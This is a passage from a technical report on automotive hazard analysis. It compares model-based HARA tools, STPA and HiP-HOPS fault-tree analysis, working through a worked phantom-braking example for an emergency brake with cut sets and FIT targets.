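These values combine into 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 situations.

### Removing combinations

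Pairing 15 malfunctions with 162 situations gives 2,430 combinations. Rating them all by hand would be tedious. Most are impossible, harmless or repetitive, and a tool can remove these in four steps.

| Step | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| Pair every malfunction with every situation | 2,430 |
| Merge malfunctions that have the same effect on the car | 810 |
| Remove situations that cannot occur | 630 |
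| Keep only pairs that can injure someone | 297 |
| Merge pairs that differ only in unnecessary conditions | 60 |

The example uses two rules to exclude situations that cannot occur. One removes speeds over 100 km/h on city streets, and the other removes pedestrians and cyclists on motorways. Together they reduce the 162 situations to 126.

The next rules describe who can get hurt. Absent, weak or late braking causes a collision only if there is something ahead to hit. Unwanted braking occurs when nothing is ahead, so it causes a collision only if a vehicle is close behind. Braking that is too strong causes a collision only if there is both something ahead, which gives the function a real reason to brake, and a vehicle close behind that can't stop in time.

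The last step applies Kemmann's test that a situation should contain only the conditions necessary for an accident. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, it makes no difference whether another vehicle is following. All of these collisions can happen in any weather, so the weather is removed too. An analyst who expects worse injuries on snow could keep the weather, but would then have 180 events to rate instead of 60.

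Eight of the 60 remaining events are cases of unwanted braking, one for each possible pair of road and speed. Section 1 rated the event on a motorway at over 100 km/h as ASIL C. Merging also avoids the artificially low exposure ratings that narrow situations can get, and a tool can produce hundreds of such situations instantly.

Kemmann tested this kind of pruning on an industrial power steering system, where nine hazards, 14 locations and 15 manoeuvres gave 1,890 combinations. One rule stated that delayed steering matters only when the driver wants to steer. Driving straight ahead implies a steering angle of zero, so the tool could discard the combination of delayed steering and driving straight ahead. The analysts made 126 judgements about hazards and locations and then examined the 52 remaining combinations, for a total of 178 assessments. All 52 were relevant, and the tool could show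 the reason for each combination it had discarded.

### Working out the effects

In the emergency brake example, the analyst decided what each malfunction does to the car. Dobi and colleagues used a tool to work out these effects for a truck. They built a library of parts, such as the engine, clutch, gearbox and brakes, and described how each part behaves normally and with particular faults.

The descriptions use signs instead of exact numbers, because engineers do not know the final values this early. The deviation of a quantity x is

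Δx = sign(x_actual − x_nominal),

so a negative deviation in acceleration means that a truck moving forward gains less speed than it should, or loses more. The tool assembles a model of the truck with exactly one fault and adds a driving situation. It then finds every behaviour that fits both. A hazard is certain if all these behaviours show it, impossible if none do, and possible if only some do.

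For example, the truck has a retarder, an additional brake that works through a rotor turning in oil. If the retarder sticks on while the driver is accelerating, the truck may accelerate more slowly or slow down. The signs alone don't determine which will happen, so the tool lists both as possible. It also finds that a clutch stuck open weakens braking because the engine can no longer help slow the truck, an effect that an analyst might overlook.

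Software can contain many different bugs, but they can hurt people only through their effect on the physical parts. For commands that are either on or off, the library therefore needs only two software faults, a missing command and an untimely one. The false decision in the phantom braking example counts as an untimely command to the brakes.

A second model places the truck on a simple grid with positions such as "close", "medium" and "far". If the area the truck could reach overlaps the possible position of a person or object, the tool reports a possible collision.

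Another part of the study, based on earlier work by Gleirscher, uses state machines, which describe a system as a set of modes and the steps between them. State machines can represent dangers that depend on earlier events. In one case, a driver parks on a steep slope and leaves the cab, and then the parking brake releases by itself. Gravity moves the truck without any action from the engine.

Engineers can also check an effect by simulating it with actual numbers. The cruise control study used Simulink, a program for modelling dynamic systems, to simulate false speed readings. A reading that was too low caused unintended acceleration, and one that was too high made the car lose speed. The simulation covered only straight driving on dry roads at medium speed. It also needed a separate model, because the study found no convenient way to connect SysML with Simulink. Unlike a model built from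 signs, a simulation can show how quickly a hazard develops, which engineers need to know for the fault-tolerant time interval.

### Rating the events

Wu and colleagues observe that in earlier modelling work the ratings still depend on expert judgement. SAHARA helps only with exposure, by comparing a new situation with similar ones that experts have already rated. A more general situation sets an upper limit for the new rating, and a more specific one sets a lower limit.

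In Kemmann's set of 148 industrial situations, 14 were duplicates that a spreadsheet search could have found. The tool found 60 situations that belonged to chains of general and special cases, so it could have helped with about 40% of the set. One limitation is that the tool treats the whole collection as inconsistent when two sets of traffic statistics give different exposure classes for the same situation.

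*Model-based Application of ISO 26262* (Suerken and Peikenkamp, 2013) presents a formal language for describing hazardous events precisely. Baumgart and colleagues use this language to rate controllability in an example from Suerken and Peikenkamp's work, where an electric power steering system adds torque although the driver has not moved the wheel and the car is travelling straight at more than 50 km/h.

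The final definition of the hazard adds up the time the torque is above a limit within a window of 100 milliseconds. Defining the hazard as any torque above the limit would include jolts too short to matter, while requiring the torque to stay above the limit without a break would miss two long pushes separated by a tiny pause. Without the window, the total would also combine two pushes that are far apart.

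The controllability rating comes from road tests in which drivers judge deliberately introduced faults as recognisable, disturbing or uncontrollable. The results give a curve for each class that shows how much torque drivers can handle and for how long. For a fault lasting 120 milliseconds, the limits are 2 newton metres for C0, 2.7 for C1 and 4.7 for C2. The fault in the example reaches 3.6 newton metres, so it is rated C2. With severity S3 and exposure E4, the event is ASIL C.

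This works for steering because the driver who feels the fault must also correct it. In the phantom braking example, the driver of the car behind must prevent the collision, so a test of the driver in the braking car would measure the wrong person. Baumgart and colleagues suggest raising the curves to account for help from other road users, but that assumes the others only add to what the driver of the faulty car can do.

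### Linking the safety goals

In the model, the safety goal for phantom braking links to all eight events with unwanted braking. These events link to the hazard, its three possible malfunctions and the functions where those malfunctions start. If the team later adds a sensor, a tool can list every rating and goal that depends on object detection.

A safety goal can also link to a safe state that already exists in the model. In the cruise control study, the system's state diagram includes a state called "disengaged", in which the driver controls the throttle again, and all three published safety goals refer to it.

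Baumgart and colleagues also describe how to check whether a safety goal prevents its hazardous event. Engineers write the goal and the event as contracts, each with an assumption about the situation and a promise about the system's behaviour. A tool then tries to prove that no behaviour the goal allows can lead to the event.

In their method, engineers derive the goal from the limits for the safest controllability class, so a new goal should pass the check automatically. The check becomes useful when somebody changes the goal later. Suppose a developer finds the braking goal too strict and allows half a second of unwanted braking. At full braking, the car could then lose about 16 km/h without violating the goal, and the check would show whether the loosened goal still rules out the hazardous event.

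### What the case studies measured

The table compares the main approaches.

| Approach | What it models | What a tool does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAHARA, by Kemmann | Situations, exposure and combined failures | Removes combinations and compares exposure ratings | 178 assessments instead of 1,890 for power steering |
| Hazard language, by Suerken and Peikenkamp | Hazardous events and safety goals | Checks safety measures against the hazards | Worked example with power steering |
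| SAFE extension of EAST-ADL, by Baumgart and colleagues | All elements of a HARA and their links | Supports tracing and formal checks | Demonstration with no measured gain |
| Truck drive train, by Dobi and colleagues | Parts, their faults and traffic scenes | Works out hazards and collisions | Tables in under a second |

The reduction from 1,890 to 178 is a 90% cut in the number of assessments, but Kemmann did not count working hours. The higher figure also applies only if an analyst without the tool would examine every combination, which few teams would do. In the separate study of 148 situations, entering them in the model took about twice as long as describing them in a spreadsheet. Kemmann attributes this to the software, because typing the same structured information into a spreadsheet template took no noticeable extra time.

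SAHARA's clearest measured benefit is consistency, since its program found errors in exposure ratings that experts had already checked. Kemmann and Trapp also hoped it would make analyses from different companies comparable, but the case studies in the dissertation do not test this.

Dobi and colleagues estimate that their tables would take several person-hours to produce by hand. They did not time anyone, and the comparison leaves out the work of building the library. Building it saves time only if engineers reuse the parts for other trucks or for later versions of the same design. Dobi and colleagues found no false alarms or missed hazards within the faults and situations they modelled.

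The cruise control study says that its functional model saves development time and cost, but it measured neither. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) presents SysML models that can supply the starting material for risk assessments under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It argues, also without measurements, that the models make the results more consistent and easier to trace, and it leaves generating them automatically to future research. A convincing test would give the same item to several teams, some with a model and some with a spreadsheet, and compare their hours, omissions and ratings, but none of these studies did this.

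### Hazards that the model cannot express

Kemmann describes SAHARA's set of situations as complete only with respect to the factors in its ontology. A tool can combine every factor in its ontology and still miss a situation that involves a factor the ontology lacks. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (2026) applies the same principle to a system that identifies risks in camera images while a car is driving. The system's ontology determines which things and relations it can represent, and its rules determine which risks it can infer from them.

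The 60 events for the emergency brake show how easily a hazard can be left out. Sudden braking on an icy bend can send a car off the road even with no vehicle behind it, but this accident can't be described in the model because the vocabulary has no word for a bend. Adding the word wouldn't be enough, because the rule that excludes unwanted braking unless there is a vehicle behind would still remove the accident.

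Another rule excludes situations with pedestrians on motorways. But people sometimes stand on motorways after a breakdown, and an emergency brake that fails to react to them can kill them. An analyst reading a spreadsheet might notice that this case is missing, whereas in a model the rule removes it before anyone sees it. The rules therefore need as careful a review as the ratings.

Also, none of the five guide words clearly covers a frozen brake request, which may keep the car braking after a pedestrian has left the road. The cruise control study covers this case with "failure to update".

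The truck study would have missed the phantom braking example. Its tool can detect that a fault makes the truck slow down unexpectedly, but unexpected braking never causes a collision in its traffic scenes, because they contain only people and objects ahead of the truck or beside it. Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider impacts from behind and name unintended braking as an example. Their finding of no missed hazards therefore does not cover rear-end collisions caused by unintended braking, one of the most obvious dangers of an automatic brake.

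Analysts can extend a model's vocabulary by working backwards from known hazards. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses hazards and their chains of causes to decide which driving conditions to include in its ontology. The conditions include fog, rain, the angle of the sun and the vehicle's speed, with numerical limits for some combinations. This makes the model less likely to lack a condition that matters for a known hazard, but analysts can't use this method to add conditions for hazards they haven't identified.

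Kemmann extended the analysis to hazards in which several functions fail together. An electric car's drive system with eight possible failures at vehicle level has 2⁸ − 1 = 255 combinations of one or more failures. The tool calculates how rare each combination would be if the system met the safety goals already set. Experts can skip any combination that would be rare enough for even the strictest rating. That left 13 combinations to assess by hand, compared with eight in an analysis of single failures.

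With the five additional assessments, eight of the system's 25 basic faults needed ASIL D, although the analysis of single failures had rated seven of them QM and one ASIL A. In one case, the motors in the wheels lose power without shutting down properly, and the wheels lock. The driver loses acceleration, steering assistance and stability at the same time. A driver can usually cope with any one of these losses, but not with all three together.

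This is a single case study, and the method needs a model of how failures spread through the system. Kemmann says such models are rare in practice. The method also still starts from a failure. If a fault-free emergency braking system misclassifies a steel bridge as a car and brakes, the table of guide words includes the unwanted braking, but only as the result of a malfunction. Analysts need another method, such as STPA, to find causes that arise when every part works as specified.

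## Can analysing control loops find hazards in which nothing has failed?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), treats an accident as a loss of control over a dangerous process, whether or not a part has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of rental cars on the ferries of Washington State. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove them.

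Failure and danger overlap only in part, as slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, show with two circles. A dead reading lamp is a failure but not dangerous, while a burst brake hose is a dangerous failure. Braking hard for a steel bridge is dangerous even though nothing has failed, so more reliable parts would not prevent it.

### The four steps

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. A loss can be anything stakeholders find unacceptable, including damage to property or reputation. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, and they advise against words such as "unsafe" and "unintended", which don't specify what is dangerous. For the emergency brake, one hazard is that the car slows too sharply for the vehicle behind to avoid a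 collision. Analysts invert this hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the car must not slow that sharply.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a model of who controls what. A controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses those actions by applying its decision rules, called the control algorithm, to its information about the process, called the process model. For a human controller, the process model is the person's mental model. The diagram shows commands and feedback instead of wiring and does not assume that every command takes effect.

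In the running example, the driver, at the top of the structure, can steer, brake, accelerate or switch the function off, and can see the road and feel the car slowing. Below the driver, the decision unit sends braking requests to the brake controller, which sets the pressure at the wheels. The camera, radar and wheel-speed sensors measure the result and send it back to the decision unit. The decision unit's process model records whether an object is in the lane, how soon the car would reach it and whether the driver is already braking. None of these sensors points backwards, so the decision unit has no information about the vehicle behind, although the hazard depends on that vehicle. Analysts can notice such a gap by drawing the loop.

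In the third step, they look for contexts in which each control action would be unsafe. A control action can be unsafe in four ways.

| How the control action is unsafe | Example for the decision unit |
|---|---|
| Not provided | It requests no braking when a stationary car is ahead and the driver has not reacted |
| Provided | It requests full braking on a motorway when the lane is clear and a car is close behind |
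| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It requests braking only when the car is too close to stop |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It keeps requesting full braking after a pedestrian has left the road |

The last row covers the frozen brake request, which the five guide words in section 3 did not clearly cover. But the four ways include no separate entry for braking that is too strong or too weak, so analysts have to record it under "provided".

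The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would act unsafely or why a safe action would have no effect. Thomas (2024) traces the probable cause of the Mars Polar Lander crash through a control loop. The probe's landing legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the sensors reported a touchdown. The computer recorded that the craft was on the ground and switched off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas add that engineers knew the sensors would produce false signals at this moment, but the software requirements did not mention these signals.

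### Phantom braking without a fault

To explain the unwanted full braking on the motorway, an analyst works backwards from the braking request. The decision unit would request full braking if its process model contained a stationary car in the lane. The analyst then looks for ways the process model could wrongly contain that car even though every sensor meets its specification.

Suppose that the road dips and then rises under a steel bridge, so that the radar points straight at the bridge from the bottom of the dip. The radar, as specified, measures distance and speed but not height, and it reports a large stationary object. Low sun blinds the camera, which reports, also as specified, that it cannot determine whether the lane is clear. The decision unit's rule is to brake for a stationary object unless the camera reports a clear lane, so the unit requests full braking.

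A car travelling at 120 km/h that brakes at 9 metres per second squared over the last 50 metres before the bridge slows to about 52 km/h in two seconds. Testing each part against its specification would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is the rule itself, which treats a blinded camera like one that confirms the object.

Engineers could forbid full braking when the camera cannot judge, but the car would then not brake at all for a lorry that had broken down under the same bridge in the same light. This is the unsafe action in the first row of the table. They might settle on partial braking, which gives the car behind more time but lengthens the stopping distance.

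The driver can also be part of a scenario. Suppose the driver sees a clear road and presses the accelerator halfway to cancel the braking. The car keeps braking because the function switches off only when the pedal is pressed almost to the floor. The designers chose this threshold to prevent a startled driver from switching the function off by accident.

A HARA considers the driver mainly when rating controllability, whereas STPA includes the driver in the control loop, so analysts can examine what the driver knows and expects. Mallya (2015), in *Using STPA in an ISO 26262 compliant process*, asked experts on the standard whether the driver belongs in an item's hazard analysis, and their answers differed.

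### Fitting the results into a HARA

Mallya's thesis at McMaster University matches the outputs of STPA to the concept phase of ISO 26262. The table applies this mapping to the phantom braking. Some matches are partial.

| STPA output | Place in the concept phase | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control structure | Item definition | The loop of driver, decision unit, brakes and sensors |
| Loss, if it is an injury | Consequence of a hazardous event | People hurt in a rear-end collision |
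| System-level hazard | Vehicle-level hazard | Braking too sharp for the vehicle behind |
| Worst-case conditions and contexts | Operational situation | Motorway with a car close behind |
| System-level constraint | Safety goal | No strong braking without an object ahead |
| Constraints from unsafe actions and scenarios | Functional safety requirements | A blinded camera does not count as confirmation |

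An unsafe control action is the closest equivalent of a malfunctioning behaviour, but the two differ when the design is wrong. ISO 26262 defines a malfunction against the design intent, and in the bridge scenario the decision unit does what its designers specified. Mallya found the 2011 edition ambiguous on this point, because one of its notes lists incorrect specification as a source of failure. ISO 21448 now covers such gaps in a specification, and under that standard the dip and the low sun would be triggering conditions.

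STPA has no equivalent of the hazardous event, the three ratings or the ASIL. Analysts using STPA assume the worst conditions and work out whether harm could follow, so they do not need to list driving situations or estimate how common each one is. Mallya proposes writing down the conditions the analysts already have in mind, combining them with the hazards, and rating the resulting events with the standard's tables. This adds steps to STPA without changing the existing ones.

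Mallya reports that Leveson and another safety researcher, Hommes, would use severity alone because exposure and controllability are subjective and new software has no track record. Mallya agrees that this would be safer, but ISO 26262 requires all three ratings. One way to ignore exposure and controllability within the ASIL table is to assume E4 and C3 for every event. S1 then gives ASIL B, S2 gives C and S3 gives D, so no event that can injure someone would fall below ASIL B.

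### Two theses and a hybrid method

Mallya tried the combined method on the battery management system of a plug-in hybrid car, which closes the contactors, the switches that connect the battery to the drive. If the car has run out of petrol, it depends on the battery, and closing the contactors too late can make it slow down unexpectedly on a motorway. Mallya rated this event S3, E4 and C2, which gives ASIL C, but presented the ratings only as examples. In the scenario behind the event, a software task misses its deadline, so the resulting requirement sets a time limit for the task.

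The E4 rating is for driving on a motorway, which suits unexpected deceleration in general, but the late command is dangerous only on a motorway with an empty tank. If most drivers are in that situation less than once a year, the exposure is E1, and the event drops from ASIL C to QM. The result depends on whether analysts rate the general hazard or the specific unsafe control action.

In *Application of STPA methodology to an automotive system*, a University of Stuttgart thesis written with the carmaker Daimler, Abidi Nasri (2018) rates the unsafe control actions. The thesis combines STPA and the HARA in an 11-step process and applies it to a cruise control. Abidi Nasri considers STPA's hazards too general to match those of a HARA and instead pairs each unsafe control action with driving situations.

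Abidi Nasri found 26 unsafe versions of the cruise control's ten control actions. Across six driving situations, these could lead to up to 156 hazardous events, but only two of the 26 are rated in the thesis. One is an unneeded command to slow down, which is rated S2, E4 and C2 on a highway, making it ASIL B. This is one level below the phantom braking in section 1 because Abidi Nasri assumes that the people involved have enough time to react.

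Rating each unsafe action separately takes more work and can lower the exposure rating, just as splitting a driving situation into many variants can. Teams can avoid both problems by rating the general hazard once and giving its ASIL to every unsafe action that leads to it.

The thesis lists one scenario for each of the 26 unsafe actions, and most involve a fault. In eight of them, the driver sees a speed reading that is too low. Only two involve no fault in the car: the driver accidentally turns on the cruise control or accidentally raises its speed. From the second, Abidi Nasri derives the constraint that the driver must not unintentionally increase the speed, but engineers can't ensure that drivers never make mistakes. A usable requirement would concern the controls, for instance the position of the buttons. Mallya's missed deadline is also a malfunction, and an analyst could have found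 it with the guide word "too late".

More recently, Nag, Ali and Roy Choudhury (2026), in *A Model Based Framework for Safety Risk Assessment*, proposed adding STPA to failure-based methods, which they argue often handle risks from software interactions and human factors poorly. Their model-based method includes these risks in the justification of each ASIL and makes the justification traceable.

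However, finding another cause does not by itself change an ASIL, because a HARA already assumes the malfunction has happened. The ASIL can change if STPA reveals a new hazardous event, or if it shows that people have less control than the team assumed. For example, a team that expected the driver to cancel unwanted braking with the accelerator would have to reconsider its controllability rating after finding the half-pressed pedal.

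One of two Daimler experts who assessed Abidi Nasri's method raised the further difficulty that the measures ISO 26262 attaches to each ASIL are largely designed for electrical and electronic failures. In the bridge scenario, more reliable hardware would still carry out the wrong rule. The system would also pass tests against its requirements, because the error is in the requirement itself.

### Comparisons with failure-based methods

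Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison so far, analysts using STPA found all the causes found with older methods and many more, at much lower cost. For details, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method.

The clearest example of a hazard in which nothing has failed comes from aviation. Mallya reports that Stringfellow and colleagues (2010) applied STPA to a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. The analysis included every scenario in an existing fault tree, plus others in which components interacted dangerously without failing. At least one of these had already led to a collision that killed many people. The cause of an accident is easier to find when analysts already know about the accident, but Leveson and Thomas say that in some other comparisons STPA was the only method that found the cause of an accident the analysts had not been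 told about.

The results for cars are more mixed. Most of these comparisons use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects upwards through the system. A variant called FMECA also ranks the failures by how critical they are. Mallya cites a study by Sotomayor (2015) of an electric power steering system, which found 137 causes of accidents with STPA and 95 with FMECA, with some overlap. These totals do not show how many of the 95 FMECA causes are missing from the STPA list, or whether one analyst simply divided the causes more finely.

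Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a system very similar to the running example. The system detects obstacles with radar and a camera, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA and STPA gave similar results. The FMEA covered software as well as hardware, and one of its examples is false brake activation caused by a software defect. Including software may explain part of the agreement, because engineers who consider how software can behave wrongly examine many of the same problems as engineers using STPA.

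In the cruise control study, Abidi Nasri compared 18 safety constraints with seven safety goals from an earlier Daimler analysis and counted the difference of 11 as new. But the constraints are more detailed than the goals, and four of them correspond to the same two goals about unwanted acceleration. The STPA-based analysis also missed at least one of Daimler's goals, preventing the car from setting off in the wrong direction. Abidi Nasri attributes this to simplifications in the model, but it still shows that an STPA-based analysis does not automatically include everything a HARA finds.

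A fair comparison of STPA with another method has to look for what each one misses. Mallya criticises Leveson and colleagues' (2014) comparison of STPA with the aircraft industry's safety assessment practice because it reports only the causes that STPA added, not any that STPA might have missed.

### Effort, judgement and probability

The other Daimler expert thought Abidi Nasri's method seemed to take more time than a HARA and that its benefits might not justify the cost. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), whose comparison Mallya reviews, found that novices needed more time for STPA than for FMEA or fault trees. By contrast, *Hazard analysis of collision avoidance system using STPA* (2014) reports moderate effort. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a simple control structure and adding detail later, and argue that finding design flaws early avoids expensive rework. Neither thesis recorded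 working hours, so neither can show whether the savings outweigh the effort.

STPA also depends on the analyst's judgement. It directs analysts to every link in the loop, but they must think of the scenarios themselves, and Abidi Nasri criticises the lack of a set technique for this. An extended version by John Thomas, Leveson's co-author, makes the third step more systematic by combining the possible values of the variables in the process model. For the emergency brake, the variables could be whether an object is ahead (yes, no or unknown), whether a car is close behind (yes or no) and whether the driver is already braking (yes or no). That gives 12 contexts, or 24 cases when each is checked with and without a braking request. An analyst who forgets the value "unknown" has only 16 cases and may miss the blinded camera.

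*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) also offers a formal structure for the scenarios, meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers check for gaps. A reviewer can use such a structure to find combinations that nobody has examined, but a variable that nobody has listed will still be missing.

STPA gives no probabilities, so analysts need another way to decide which of 26 unsafe actions to deal with first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them by the losses they can cause, and a guide by the Finnish research centre VTT (2023) includes prioritisation as an extension of the method. Leveson and Thomas also object to the usual failure probabilities, because software and people do not fail at random. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had predicted that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks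 in 2013.

That case shows that a predicted failure rate can be badly wrong, but engineers can still measure how often a dangerous situation occurs. A manufacturer could record how often its cars approach a bridge through a dip in low sun, and how often the camera then reports that it can't judge. From these figures, it could estimate how often the phantom braking would occur, even though no part has failed.

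## How are the causes of a hazard traced through a model of the architecture?

The ASIL C rating for phantom braking in section 1 is the same whether the fault is in the radar or the brake controller. Engineers look for the causes in a separate task called safety analysis. Once they have drafted an architecture, they search it for everything that could produce the malfunction.

A safety analysis starts from malfunctions, as the HARA does, but engineers take the ASIL as given and check whether the design meets the requirements that come with it. Walker, Torchiaro and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis and Synthesis Concepts Supporting Engineering Scenarios*, add that the analysis may uncover new hazards, which then need their own ratings.

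### From part to effect and from effect to part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which section 4 compared with STPA, dates from the late 1940s. It starts with the failure of a part and traces the effects. Engineers often score each failure for severity, probability and ease of detection. For the emergency brake, one entry could be "radar reports an object that is not there", with the effect "no braking, because the camera reports a clear lane". This entry is correct only while the camera works. A conventional FMEA covers one failure at a time, so it misses the case in which both sensors are wrong.

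Fault tree analysis, in use since the 1960s, traces an unwanted result, called the top event, back to the parts that can cause it. Engineers work out the immediate causes of the top event, then the causes of those causes, and stop at basic events that they do not break down further. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur together.

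Engineers then reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one of them prevents the top event. A minimal cut set with only one event is a single point of failure.

Both methods take a lot of manual work, so teams often perform them only once or twice in the life of a system, according to Papadopoulos, Walker and colleagues in *Engineering Failure Analysis & Design Optimisation with HiP-HOPS*. If the design changes after an analysis, nobody sees the effect on safety until the next one.

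### Local rules for each component

HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) is a method and tool from the University of Hull that generates fault trees and FMEA tables from a system model. Engineers write a few rules for each component, which state how its outputs can deviate and which internal faults or input deviations cause each deviation. A deviation is usually an omission (the output is missing), a commission (there is an output when there should be none) or a malfunction such as a wrong value or a late signal. The rules refer only to the component's own faults, inputs and outputs, so engineers can store them in a library and reuse them in other designs.

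EAST-ADL, the vehicle architecture language from section 3, records the same information in an error model. Each component has in-ports for faults that reach it and out-ports for failures it passes on, and propagation links connect the ports of different components. The error model distinguishes internal faults, such as a broken part, from process faults, which are mistakes in design or implementation. Engineers can also attach an ASIL to a fault or failure.

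EAST-ADL describes how failures spread but does not analyse them. In *Enhancing the EAST-ADL Error Model with HiP-HOPS Semantics* (2014), Sharvia, Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore wrote a program that translates the error model into input for HiP-HOPS. Internal faults become basic events, but the paper's translation table has no entry for process faults.

In the running example, suppose the radar and the camera share a power supply. As in section 4, the decision unit requests full braking when the radar reports a stationary object, unless the camera reports a clear lane. The components have six internal faults that matter for unwanted braking.

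| Label | Internal fault |
|---|---|
| B | The brake controller applies the brakes without a request |
| U | The decision unit requests braking without a reason |
| P | The supply voltage drops |
| R | The radar reports an object that is not there |
| F | The camera reports an object that is not there |
| D | The camera stops reporting |

In the rules below, C stands for commission, O for omission and L for a low voltage.

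| Component | Rules |
|---|---|
| Brake controller | C-brakes = B OR C-request |
| Decision unit | C-request = U OR (C-radar AND (C-camera OR O-camera)) |
| Radar | C-radar = R OR L-supply |
| Camera | C-camera = F; O-camera = D OR L-supply |
| Power supply | L-supply = P |

The camera needs two rules because a camera that reports nothing is as dangerous here as one that reports a false object. The rules also assume that low voltage disturbs the radar's distance measurement and switches the camera off.

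### Deriving the fault tree and its cut sets

The algorithm starts at the hazard, C-brakes, and works backwards. One of its causes is C-request, so the algorithm follows the connection to the decision unit and inserts that component's rule. It continues in this way until only internal faults remain. The result is this fault tree:

- Unwanted braking (OR)
  - B
  - Unwanted braking request (OR)
    - U
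    - Both sensors support braking (AND)
      - Radar reports a false object (OR): R, P
      - Camera reports a false object or nothing (OR): F, D, P

Written as a formula, the tree is

C-brakes = B OR U OR ((R OR P) AND (F OR D OR P)).

P appears on both sides of the AND, so a voltage drop satisfies both sides by itself. The formula therefore simplifies to

C-brakes = B OR U OR P OR (R AND F) OR (R AND D).

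The five minimal cut sets are {B}, {U}, {P}, {R, F} and {R, D}. The most useful discovery is {P}, because a fault in the shared supply defeats both the radar and the camera, even though the camera appears on a block diagram to protect against a false object from the radar. Sharvia and colleagues' example has the same weakness. A standby component takes over when the primary one fails, but both receive their data from the same input component, and the tool identifies a fault in that component as a single point of failure.

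HiP-HOPS also converts the cut sets into an FMEA table that covers combinations of faults. For R, the table would show that the fault does not cause unwanted braking alone, but does if F or D is also present.

Sometimes the connections form a loop, so that event A causes event B, which causes A. HiP-HOPS then includes the circular logic only once and warns the engineer to check for a modelling error.

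Papadopoulos and colleagues report that HiP-HOPS can usually analyse models with thousands of failure modes in a few seconds. A program can therefore use it to compare many designs. For a ship's fuel system with 19,683 possible arrangements, a designer compared 12 by hand and chose one whose parts cost 45,000. The automatic search found one whose parts cost 43,000, but it would be out of service about three times as often. This design ranked higher only because the comparison used the price of the parts plus the expected cost of losing the ship. A carmaker using such a search would first have to set a maximum failure rate for all designs.

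In *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020), the HiP-HOPS results for an industrial safety system matched those of a reference model in a separate fault tree program. This is good evidence that the algorithm combines the rules correctly, but it is not evidence that they are complete, because two programs with the same gap in their failure data would also give matching results.

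### Targets for random hardware failures

When failure rates are available, engineers can estimate how often the top event will occur and compare the estimate with the target rates from section 1, which are in FIT (failures per billion hours). Part 5 of ISO 26262, which covers hardware, also sets two targets for the architecture. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) lists them together with the target rates.

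| ASIL | Rate of violating the safety goal | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | At most 100 FIT | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| C | At most 100 FIT | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| D | At most 10 FIT | At least 99% | At least 90% |

There is no target rate for ASIL A. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) describes the rate target as required for ASIL C and D but only recommended for B. Walker and colleagues stress that the numbers are suggestions, which a manufacturer can adapt if, for example, it has trusted field data. Infineon, another chip maker, notes that the 2018 edition offers two alternative methods for evaluating random hardware failures, so a calculated rate is not the only way to comply.

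For a part with a constant failure rate λ, the probability that it fails within a lifetime T is

1 − e^(−λT) ≈ λT,

where the approximation holds if λT is small. In Compliance uses 9,500 hours as a typical lifetime for a car. Suppose that R has a rate of 500 FIT and D a rate of 700 FIT. Their probabilities over the lifetime are then 0.475% and 0.665%. If the faults are independent and nobody repairs either one, the probability of having both is about 0.0032%. Dividing this by 9,500 hours gives an average rate of 3.3 FIT.

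The table shows the same calculation for every cut set, with a rate of 300 FIT for F. All of these rates are invented.

| Minimal cut set | Contribution to unwanted braking |
|---|---|
| {B} | 20 FIT |
| {U} | 30 FIT |
| {P} | 15 FIT |
| {R, F} | 1.4 FIT |
| {R, D} | 3.3 FIT |
| Total | About 70 FIT |

The sensors fail much more often than the other parts but contribute little to the total, because two of them must be wrong at once. The total meets the target for ASIL C. If the team changed the severity from S2 to S3, a change considered in section 1, the goal would become ASIL D and the same design would exceed the ASIL D target by a factor of seven.

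The design also misses both architecture targets for ASIL C. The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's total failure rate that comes from faults that cannot violate the safety goal alone. Single points of failure account for 65 of the 1,565 FIT, so the metric is 95.8%, below the required 97%. The latent fault metric is the share of the remaining failure rate that comes from faults that do not stay hidden until another fault occurs. It is zero because nothing in the design detects a faulty sensor.

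Engineers can improve both figures with safety mechanisms, which detect faults and bring the system to a safe state. A mechanism's diagnostic coverage is the share of faults it detects. In Compliance gives the example of a chip that drives a power steering motor and has a dangerous failure rate of 28 FIT. A check on the motor current detects 90% of these failures and leaves 2.8 FIT undetected. The other 25.2 FIT are dangerous only if the check has already failed. In the example, such double failures account for 0.02% of the total probability.

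If similar checks caught 90% of B, U and P, the three single points of failure would contribute 6.5 FIT instead of 65. A test at every start could catch a faulty sensor and keep the function switched off. Both sensors would then have to fail during the same drive, which is so rare that the pairs would add almost nothing. With a perfect start-up test and no faults in the checks themselves, the design would meet all three targets for ASIL D.

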